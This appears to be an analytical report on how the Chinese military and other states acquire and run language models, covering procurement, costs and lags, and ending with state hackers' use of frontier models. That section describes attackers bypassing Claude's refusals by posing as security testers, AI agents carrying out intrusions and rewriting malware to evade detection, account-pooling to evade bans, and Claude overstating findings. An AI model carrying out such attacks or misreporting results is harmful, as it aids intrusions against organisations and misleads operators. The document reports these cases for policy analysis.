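| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building agents, with no internet connection | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Other units sought DeepSeek for controlling groups of drones and for propaganda and "psychological attack". The mix of paperwork, intelligence and cyber operations is similar to the American one.

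DeepSeek suited the PLA because its weights were open and its developer was Chinese. PLA researchers also liked that it ran on Huawei's processors. Some suppliers already had military customers and only had to change one component, as Palantir did when it added Claude to Maven. TRS, which sells software for analyzing public information, moved its own model to a DeepSeek base in April 2024 and added R1 by March 2025. Its 2024 annual report lists two PLA universities and "multiple defense departments" among its customers.

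### Who supplies the PLA

Models from civilian laboratories usually reach the PLA through contractors. The PLA has added many new suppliers while keeping its old ones. CSET studied 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices name 1,560 organizations, of which 338 won at least two contracts. Almost three-quarters of the 338 are firms that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. The firms reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than either state-owned companies or research institutes. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or institutes with defense ties.

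Private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* identified in 2025. Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker, has defense contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (at least a few million dollars) and sells hardware built mainly around Huawei's processors. DeepSeek itself need not be involved in these contracts or sales.

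The congressional investigators think at least one developer, Zhipu, may have a closer connection to the armed forces. They have "moderate confidence" that visits to the company by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force indicate a channel between the company and the bureau. The bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage.

### Why a tender is not fielding

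After a unit publishes a tender, a company has to win the contract and deliver a working system, security staff have to approve it, and users have to learn it and keep using it. Any of these steps can fail without leaving a public record.

The largest study of tenders suggests that many are for experiments. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset. Most had fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues did not count tenders by use, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their sample includes no classified tenders, and the PLA published the open ones partly to attract companies new to defense, so it probably overstates the share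 of work that commercial firms do and misses the most sensitive projects.

DeepSeek tenders are also a tiny part of PLA purchasing. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of them in six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means about fifty, roughly one notice in 90,000 was for DeepSeek. A Reuters review, published by The Jerusalem Post (2025), found a dozen tenders that called for DeepSeek and one for Qwen. These counts show that DeepSeek was the most popular model among the units that wanted one, but they don't show that many units wanted one.

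PLA purchasing can move quickly. In November 2024 a customer that was probably part of the PLA sought a generative AI system to detect disease outbreaks from online information, and by December it had ranked the bidders. Buying the cyber range may have taken longer. The congressional investigators cite a notice of July 10, 2026, for a cyber range using DeepSeek. It contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui notice of March 2025. Two units may have copied the same specification, or one unit may still have been trying to buy its range sixteen months later. The investigators did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

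Announcements by researchers and manufacturers are weaker evidence than tenders. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometers an hour, and said that DeepSeek powered it. Norinco had only weeks to work with R1, so it most likely added a DeepSeek model to an existing vehicle.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. The planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, so the comparison is not serious. Reuters could not verify the claim.

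The best public evidence of everyday use comes from outside the PLA. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who worked on two of the PLA's fighter jets, said in 2025 that the institute's staff were using DeepSeek. Police forces have mostly used it to draft documents. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some military pilot projects were under way by October 2025, but adoption was still "nascent".

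### What PLA writers worry about

PLA researchers see a shortage of suitable data as a major obstacle. In November 2023, members of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that there was too little text for training models on defense technology and that state secrets were difficult to use. Models also go out of date. An article in *PLA Daily* in August 2024 pointed out that they can draw only on their training data, so they cannot replace fresh intelligence.

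A Norinco research institute proposed an answer in a patent application that October. It would train a version of ChatGLM on five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The system would also keep a separate store of recent intelligence and add relevant items from it to each question. Updating the store is much easier than retraining the model. But the design depends on agencies sharing their most closely guarded material, and the application does not show that they agreed to.

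Trust is the other main concern. ChatBIT's developers wrote that current language models make things up too often to be used directly for intelligence work. Other researchers at the academy warned in February 2024 that putting tools like ChatGPT into command systems could have catastrophic consequences. These articles suggest that some of the delay is deliberate, as it was at the Pentagon in 2023.

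Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged R1 too large for small drones and recommended the "more compact" V3, though they noted that V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, and neither would fit on a small drone. The experts may have meant the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Such mistakes are a reason not to rely on PLA papers to judge what the PLA can do.

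The PLA also has doubts about its officers, and Probasco and colleagues say that it sees AI decision support as a way to make up for their weaknesses. This gives it a stronger motive to adopt such tools than most armed forces have, but an officer who cannot make a sound plan alone is less likely to notice when a model's plan is bad. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences recommended introducing the tools gradually, measuring the results and keeping people in the process, which would require the trained staff that the PLA fears it lacks.

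Some of the requested systems would also concentrate control. One tender sought the ability to direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system should meet less resistance in a force that makes its decisions at headquarters, because it wouldn't require giving junior officers more authority. But an enemy can jam the links to the aircraft, so PLA researchers also work on small models that run on the drones themselves. Commanders would have to trust those models to act without instructions.

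Politics also limits the choice of model. Researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could weaken the Communist Party's ideological control of intelligence work. A Chinese model avoids that problem, but Haver points out that one trained to follow the party's views may give commanders answers that repeat what the party already believes.

### Requests for Nvidia chips

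PLA units have kept asking for American chips that the export controls cover. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 a unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two months later another tender was for a server with H20s.

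Sixteen H100s cost about $640,000, at $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Two H100s can hold the larger of the two models at two bytes per parameter, so the laboratory probably wanted to adapt the models or run many copies, not just try them out. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a model near the frontier.

Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs and that small quantities of secondhand Nvidia chips enabled nothing new.

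The evidence suggests that the PLA still has some need for American chips, but not how much. Reuters found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and seven universities with military ties had filed 35 patent applications citing Nvidia's A100 chips, against 15 citing Huawei's Ascend chips. This shows a preference among researchers, many of whom may have had the chips before the 2022 controls, but not that fielded systems need them. Many PLA tenders require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot measure how many American chips the PLA uses. But units have also asked for Nvidia H100s, which sellers cannot legally supply, and they would have little reason to do so if Huawei's chips met every need. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of NUDT told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree".

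The PLA's larger dependence on Nvidia is indirect. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, and a PLA unit that downloads the model benefits from those chips without owning any. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support (*Moolenaar*, 2026), which Nvidia said was meant to promote its ecosystem and improve its products. The committee's chairman wanted strict enforcement of the requirement that buyers of H200 chips certify that the chips will not serve military purposes. A Chinese company could honestly sign that certificate, train a model and publish it, and the PLA could download it the same day. Controls on military buyers therefore do little to keep language models from the PLA unless they also slow civilian developers.

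### Comparison with the American armed forces

The months in this table count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Early official attention | Task Force Lima, month 8 | *PLA Daily* articles, month 4 |
| First military product or experiment | NIPRGPT, month 18 | DataExa's Tianji, month 12 |
| First users | Anthropic's military customers, month 18, according to the company | TRS's military customers, by month 25, according to the company |
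| Access for most staff | GenAI.mil, month 36 | No public evidence |
| Use in a war | Iran, 2026 | No public evidence |

The PLA seems to have been faster in the early stages of adoption, but the American forces are clearly ahead in the later ones. Some of this reflects what each side publishes, since the Pentagon advertises its platform and the PLA may have secret systems. But three million people could hardly use a chatbot for a year without some public sign of it, so the PLA probably had nothing on the scale of GenAI.mil by late 2026.

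According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, the CSET researchers argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that the PLA gains from cheap, fast experiments, while American defense purchasing had long "moved at a glacial pace". The dates support only a small advantage for the PLA. If the Anhui cyber range followed the usual timeline of three to six months, its users received it between June and September 2025, five to eight months after R1 came out. ChatGPT took nearly seven months to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced the deal. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview, which would put the cyber range nine to twelve months behind o1-preview.

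The PLA's main advantage is that it does not need a supplier's consent. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude after its dispute with Anthropic. A PLA unit that has downloaded DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax can switch between them on its own network, and the developers cannot forbid particular uses. But by relying on open-weight models, it gives up the strongest ones, such as Mythos Preview, which the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying months before any open-weight model had comparable cyber skills.

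### Lag, money and organizational change

PLA units asked for DeepSeek one to two months after R1's release, about six months after an American company first offered a model of similar ability. If delivery took the usual time, the units would have received DeepSeek nine to twelve months after the American model became available. There is no public record of when they began using it regularly.

Individual purchases cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. The model was free, so most of the money went to servers, software and contractors.

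The PLA needed little organizational change to buy the tools, because contractors fitted them to existing office, intelligence and training work. Using them in command would require shared secret data and officers able to question a model's advice, and PLA writers doubt that the force has enough of either.

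## Other states: buying, building or downloading a model

The PLA can rely on downloads because Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. Most other governments have no such company at home and too little money to create one. They can pay a foreign supplier for access, support a domestic developer, or download a model that someone else has published. Rich states often do all three at once.

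### France and Mistral

Europe's leading developer is Mistral, a private company founded in Paris in 2023. The table gives its models' scores and ranks from Epoch AI's *Mistral Large*, *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*, *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* and *Mistral Medium 3*. The last column measures time from the first American model to reach about the same score.

| Model | Released | Score | Rank at release | Lag in months |
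|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 120 | 3rd of 43 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 126 | 4th of 68 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 129 | 11th of 93 | 5 to 6 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 133 | 25th of 115 | 8 |

The 16-month lag overstates how far behind Mistral Large 2 was. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and kept the top score for about a year, which Epoch AI found was a longer lead than any model has had since. Mistral Large 2 came only about four months after an American model overtook GPT-4. A follower could stay near the top in 2024 because the top score was hardly rising.

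Mistral's rank then fell steadily. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first ones, while Mistral took nine months to release its own, the Magistral series, in June 2025. Mistral Medium 3 is now about 40 points below the best model. A newer model, Mistral Medium 3.5, ranked 32nd of 46 models, and tenth of the 18 open-weight ones, in Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). A French ministry that wanted the strongest model it could run on its own servers would have chosen one of the nine open-weight models ranked above it.

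The French state did not pay for most of this. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, published that December, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement on December 16, 2025, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The agreement covers the armed services and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, and the ministry's AI agency oversees it, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). It runs for three years and lets the forces keep the models on their own premises, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

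France signed its framework agreement in the same month that the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, three years after ChatGPT's release. GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch, whereas the framework agreement only allows French units to place orders. France was therefore about as fast as the United States at signing a contract, but probably slower at putting a model into use. It also accepted a weaker model in exchange for a supplier that no foreign government can order to stop supplying it.

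### South Korea's national competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five groups to develop models, led by LG, SK Telecom, Naver, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It offered them about 530 billion won ($390 million), much of it as access to chips, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews until two were left. An even split would give each group $78 million, well below the cost of a leading American system. Nvidia later agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government.

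LG's K-EXAONE led the first review in January 2026, scoring highest on 10 of 13 tests, according to The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* (2026). Naver and NC AI dropped out. Naver had reused a part of Alibaba's Qwen that processes images, but the ministry wanted models trained from scratch.

By August the order had reversed, and the two start-ups were ahead of the two conglomerates. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reported that Motif 3, from a start-up that joined the competition late, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and the new K-EXAONE scored 31. Horowitz would expect young organizations to do better at something new, but four companies are too few to test that.

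Motif 3 ranked fourth among the world's open-weight models. In January the best Korean model had ranked seventh, Digital Today reports. Motif 3's lag in months is harder to estimate because the scores Edaily reports are not on Epoch AI's scale. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model that summer, trailed the frontier by four to six months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 150 on Epoch AI's scale, a level GPT-5 had reached in August 2025. If Motif 3 falls between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was six months to a year behind the frontier.

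A "sovereign" model can still rely heavily on foreign research. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an SK Telecom model with 688 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token. Its layers match DeepSeek-V3's in number (61) and width, and like DeepSeek-V3 it has 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and activates eight at a time. SK Telecom's engineers also reduced the number of attention heads, the parts that relate each word to the others, to 64 after reading Moonshot's published results. The company trained the weights itself, so nobody can withdraw the model, but Chinese laboratories had already paid to find out that the design works.

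### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates tried to build a large model early and then changed its approach. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute followed Falcon-40B with Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The run used about seven million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

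Early testers placed Falcon-180B between GPT-4 and the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which suggests a lag of under ten months. In February 2024 Abu Dhabi promised $300 million to develop the series further, but the next generations of models were much smaller. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and the technology group G42 published K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

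The Emirates bought computing power. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 to import up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A rack of 72 costs $6 million to $6.5 million, according to an unnamed source quoted by 3DTested, so the full allowance would cost about $3 billion. If a GB300 trains about as fast as a B200 and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in five or six months. The Emirates could therefore afford the chips for a frontier model of mid-2025. They would still need experienced researchers, and their access to the chips would depend on American licenses.

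### What a downloaded model costs to run

Moonshot AI promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the model's weights by July 27, 2026, and did so. The license is free, does not ban military use, and exempts internal use from its commercial conditions. A government therefore pays only for hardware and staff.

The hardware has to hold 2.8 trillion parameters in memory. Moonshot stores most of them as four-bit numbers, half a byte each, which gives 1.4 terabytes. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, points out that the files actually take up 1.56 terabytes, because the format needs extra scaling numbers and Moonshot keeps some parts at higher precision. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves 0.74 terabytes for the text the model is working on. Eight of the older B200s fall 25 gigabytes short, so the model won't load.

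States without the newest chips can use a larger number of older ones. Spheron lists 32 H100s as an alternative, and a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a successful installation on 16 H200s.

| Hardware | Price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, rented by the hour from Spheron | $53.92 an hour | $472,000 |
| Eight B300s, rented by the month from DataPacket | $40,228 a month | $483,000 |
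| 32 H100s, rented by the hour from Spheron | $70.40 an hour | $617,000 |
| One rack of 72 GB300s, bought outright | $6 to 6.5 million | About $1.6 million over four years |

The monthly price comes from DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*. Spheron's hourly prices are for spare capacity, which a customer can lose at short notice, so a ministry would probably want the monthly contract. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more because a big cluster serves many users more efficiently, and the last row is closer to that size. Electricity adds little to the cost, since a server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, or roughly $10,000 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

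K3 can run on one server because it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Open Zeka, a computer supplier, sent 64 short requests at once to a server with eight B300s, which generated about 1,800 tokens a second, or 28 per user, faster than most people read. At that rate, the server could generate 52 million tokens in an eight-hour day. An official who asks 50 questions a day and gets 1,000 tokens per answer, including hidden reasoning, uses 50,000 tokens a day. One server could then support about 1,000 officials, or fewer if they all send requests at the same time of day.

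Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for hosted access, so the same 52 million tokens would cost about $780 a day, or $194,000 over 250 working days. The ministry's own server costs two and a half times as much, and would be cheaper only if it were busy more than 57 percent of the time, day and night. The extra $290,000 a year buys control, since no foreign company sees the questions or can close the account.

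A small state would probably rent two servers, in case one fails, and pay about $1 million a year plus the salaries of a few engineers. If K3 is more than it needs, it can run gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, on a single H100 for about $19,000 a year at Spheron's rate. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of about 140, higher than Mistral Medium 3's.

The necessary skills are also for hire. The cloud company Hyperstack had K3 answering questions the day after its release, eleven minutes after starting the software. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a firm that served the model on the first day using only the public download. But Dieu and Murthy (2026) recall in *Under the Hood* that running it well took several teams at the cloud company DigitalOcean, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. *Kimi K3*, by the developers of vLLM, the free software that many of these firms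 use, warns that the model sometimes garbles its requests to other programs. A ministry without such engineers could pay a local contractor, as PLA units do.

### Buying access, and what it costs in independence

Buying is the quickest way to get a frontier model into use. NATO took six months to go from listing its requirements to buying Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025. The purchase gave its members a version of the software that American forces use, including its language models.

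A supplier can also withdraw access. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, less than two months after newspapers reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Israel has one of the world's strongest software industries and a close alliance with the United States, but Microsoft applied its terms of service to the unit as it would to any customer. A smaller state would have even less influence over a supplier.

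Chinese hosted models raise a different concern for governments because they send users' questions to servers in China. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries barred it from official devices. These measures targeted the app. A ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends nothing to China, though it still has to trust that the developers did not train biases or hidden behavior into the model.

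Choosing a Chinese supplier can also bring pressure from Washington. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors. The government withdrew the announcement within days. Singapore attracted much less attention in November 2025, when its national AI program switched the base of its Southeast Asian language models from Llama to Qwen. Downloading a model requires no delivery, contract or foreign technicians, so there is little for anyone to object to.

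### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has lacked legal access to advanced Western chips since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it still builds models. Sber, the state-controlled bank that had copied GPT-3's design on a small scale, introduced GigaChat in April 2023, and the internet company Yandex introduced YandexGPT a month later. In November 2025 Sber published a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, which had come out eleven months earlier. The similar size does not mean that the model is as capable as V3, which was well behind the frontier by then.

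Other Russian companies saved computing power by building on the weights of Chinese models. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, starting from a Qwen model, and T-Bank, a large private bank, also based its models on Qwen.

Civilian products don't show what the Russian armed forces use, and the forces don't need to wait for a Russian model. Any unit can download and run K3 if it can get the chips, and sanctions are much less effective against a buyer who needs so few. The 32 H100s in the table have a combined total processing performance of about 506,000, only 4 percent of the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips. Other sanctions may still forbid the deal, but a front company could easily hide an order that small. vLLM also links to a version of K3 for Huawei's processors, which American companies do not sell.

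Much less is known about Iran. In March 2025 it presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology and meant to keep working when the country was cut off from the internet. A downloaded model would meet that requirement, unlike one hosted abroad. In February 2025 North Korean state media showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University using ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not offer it in North Korea. Neither country is known to have trained a model near the frontier. Their hackers' use of foreign models is better documented than use by their armies or ministries.

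### Whether money still matters

Open weights have sharply reduced what Horowitz calls financial intensity, at least for using a model. Money is almost no obstacle now for a state that wants one good model in one headquarters. Moonshot paid to train K3, volunteers and companies wrote the software that runs it, and a government can have a working copy for half a million dollars a year. That is about a seventh of what France spent on computing for BLOOM in 2022. K3 was four to six months behind the frontier, while BLOOM was 26 months behind GPT-3.

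Running a model costs more when many people use it. By the estimate above, 10,000 officials need ten servers, or about $5 million a year. Programs that work on their own for hours need far more computing power. One that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping takes up a thirty-sixth of a server, so a cyber command running a thousand of them would need about 28 servers, at more than $13 million a year. This is still cheap by military standards, but it would be a noticeable expense for a poor state, which would also have to find 224 scarce chips.

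France and South Korea train their own models even though training is as expensive as ever and their best models are worse than ones they could download for free. The usual defense is that foreign developers might stop publishing, which is a realistic worry given Beijing's talks with its companies about restricting overseas access. A country that depends on downloads would then be stuck with the last model it downloaded while the frontier advanced by 14 points a year. If Motif 3 trails K3 by about six months, a Korean developer that kept up its pace would pass K3 about six months after the releases stopped. Mistral is further behind and would take longer.

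Insuring against that is reasonable, but $390 million is a lot to pay for a benefit that Korea's armed forces may never need. The protection is also incomplete, because both countries train on Nvidia's chips. Most other states do not have this option and would do better to download the best model available, keep a copy, and spend their money on people who can use it.

### Lag, money and organizational change

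France's best model of May 2025 was eight months behind the American frontier, and later French models have probably fallen further behind. South Korea's best was roughly six months to a year behind in August 2026. A state that downloaded K3 could run a model four to six months behind the frontier within days of K3's release. There are few public dates for when states began using models regularly. France signed its military agreement 36 months after ChatGPT's release.

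South Korea set aside about $390 million for its competition, and the United Arab Emirates could spend about $3 billion on the chips it may import. Each server running K3 costs about $0.5 million a year and can support up to about 1,000 office workers.

A government can download a model with a few engineers, a secure server room and little reorganization, but to build one it must pick developers and pay them for years, as South Korea has begun to do.

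## State hackers and frontier models

Government hackers can open an account with an American company under a false name and use its newest public model the same day, without waiting for their country to build a model or for someone else to publish one. Hosted access could cut their lag to almost nothing. The companies that run the models have published a good deal about what state-linked groups have achieved with this access.

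### The Chinese operation of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing defenses. Anthropic had opened Claude Code to all customers in May, so the group needed at most about four months to build a large operation around it.

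Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and made the final decisions about what to take.

The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did and is a poor guide to the quality of that work. Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

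The estimate calls for some caution because it rests on patterns of activity that only Anthropic can see. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defense, a use the report recommends. However, the report discloses that Claude invented results, which a company trying to advertise its model would be unlikely to volunteer. The group relied mostly on free, widely available attack tools, so Claude seems to have added speed and scale more than new methods.

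### The record to late 2026

State-linked groups had used language models for smaller jobs well before this. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which had mostly used them for research, translation and simple programming. Google's reports still showed fairly modest use two years later. CyberScoop, a security news site, interpreted Google's February 2026 findings to mean that state groups used its model Gemini as one tool among many. One North Korean group consulted Gemini several days a week, often when its programmers got stuck.

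By May, state hackers were using the models more heavily. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, another North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test attacks on them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company, though Google does not report whether it gained access. The first case in which Google believes AI helped develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw involved criminals rather than state hackers.

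The most successful state-linked case on record is Russian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an operator whose methods and targets match Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took mail from at least eight. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It used AI at every stage, although a person made each targeting decision. When security products recognized its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have usually been able to slow attackers by learning to recognize their tools, and such rewriting makes that much less effective.

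Anthropic found a second espionage group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organizations. One of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The group also used 13 AI agents to collect public material on a schedule, some of it from American military websites. This looks like work for a state, but Anthropic does not say it was. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is unusual for a Chinese intelligence service.

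In November Google went further and announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence. It used software updates to attack computers whose owners had not yet installed them. Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The operator spoke Russian, but that does not prove they worked for Russia, and they were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

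John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic's cases mostly fit that description. A lag hinders these attackers less because they can do well with a six-month-old model, whereas a hacker who wants to find a new flaw before defenders do needs the best model available.

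Criminals and activists have gained as much from frontier models as states have, perhaps more. A single French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations, many of them connected with European politics. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. States' use of these models is therefore harder to count, because investigators used to infer a government's involvement partly from an attack's sophistication.

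The record also leaves out hackers who avoided the companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more skilled hackers may choose open models to escape its monitoring. The known cases may therefore involve the more careless hackers.

### Running a private copy

A state that runs its own copy of an open-weight model gains secrecy but has to use a weaker model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, measured the gap in July 2026 by testing the open-weight model Kimi K3. They first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores how far it gets toward a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, Zhipu's June model and the best open-weight model until then. But K3 never gained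 full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 could get partway through many of the attacks, which mainly helps experts who can finish them.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models in six and seven.

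Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, a hacker would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. Real networks rarely allow that many tries. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also built with a way through, and the model started with access to it.

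The test may also overstate the practical gap. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a hacker with an ordinary account faces those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Several groups have converted the difference into months:

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag in cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
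| UK AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first three rows come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It is more confident in its results on the short tasks than on the networks, because it has only a few networks. The Decoder reports the Lyptus figure and an estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Lyptus lag equals this doubling time, so the best open models should manage tasks about half as long as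 the best closed ones.

These lags are close to the four-to-eight-month lag of Chinese models in general. They also help explain why a Chinese state group used Claude in 2025, when it could have downloaded a Chinese model. Open models were six to ten months behind, so the group apparently thought Claude was worth the risk that Anthropic would notice.

Private copies have since become more attractive because they are much cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. Open models are also starting to produce finished attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

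### What account bans and identity checks do

Anthropic responded to the Chinese operation mainly by closing the group's accounts over ten days as it mapped the campaign. By then the group had already broken into several organizations. Detecting the operation did let Anthropic warn the targets and tell the authorities, who would otherwise have learned of it much later or not at all. That exposure is probably a bigger loss to a spy service than the accounts.

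Hackers now treat accounts as disposable. Google found one Chinese group testing a program that automatically registers premium accounts and passes the text-message check. Another used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a single ban hardly interrupts its work.

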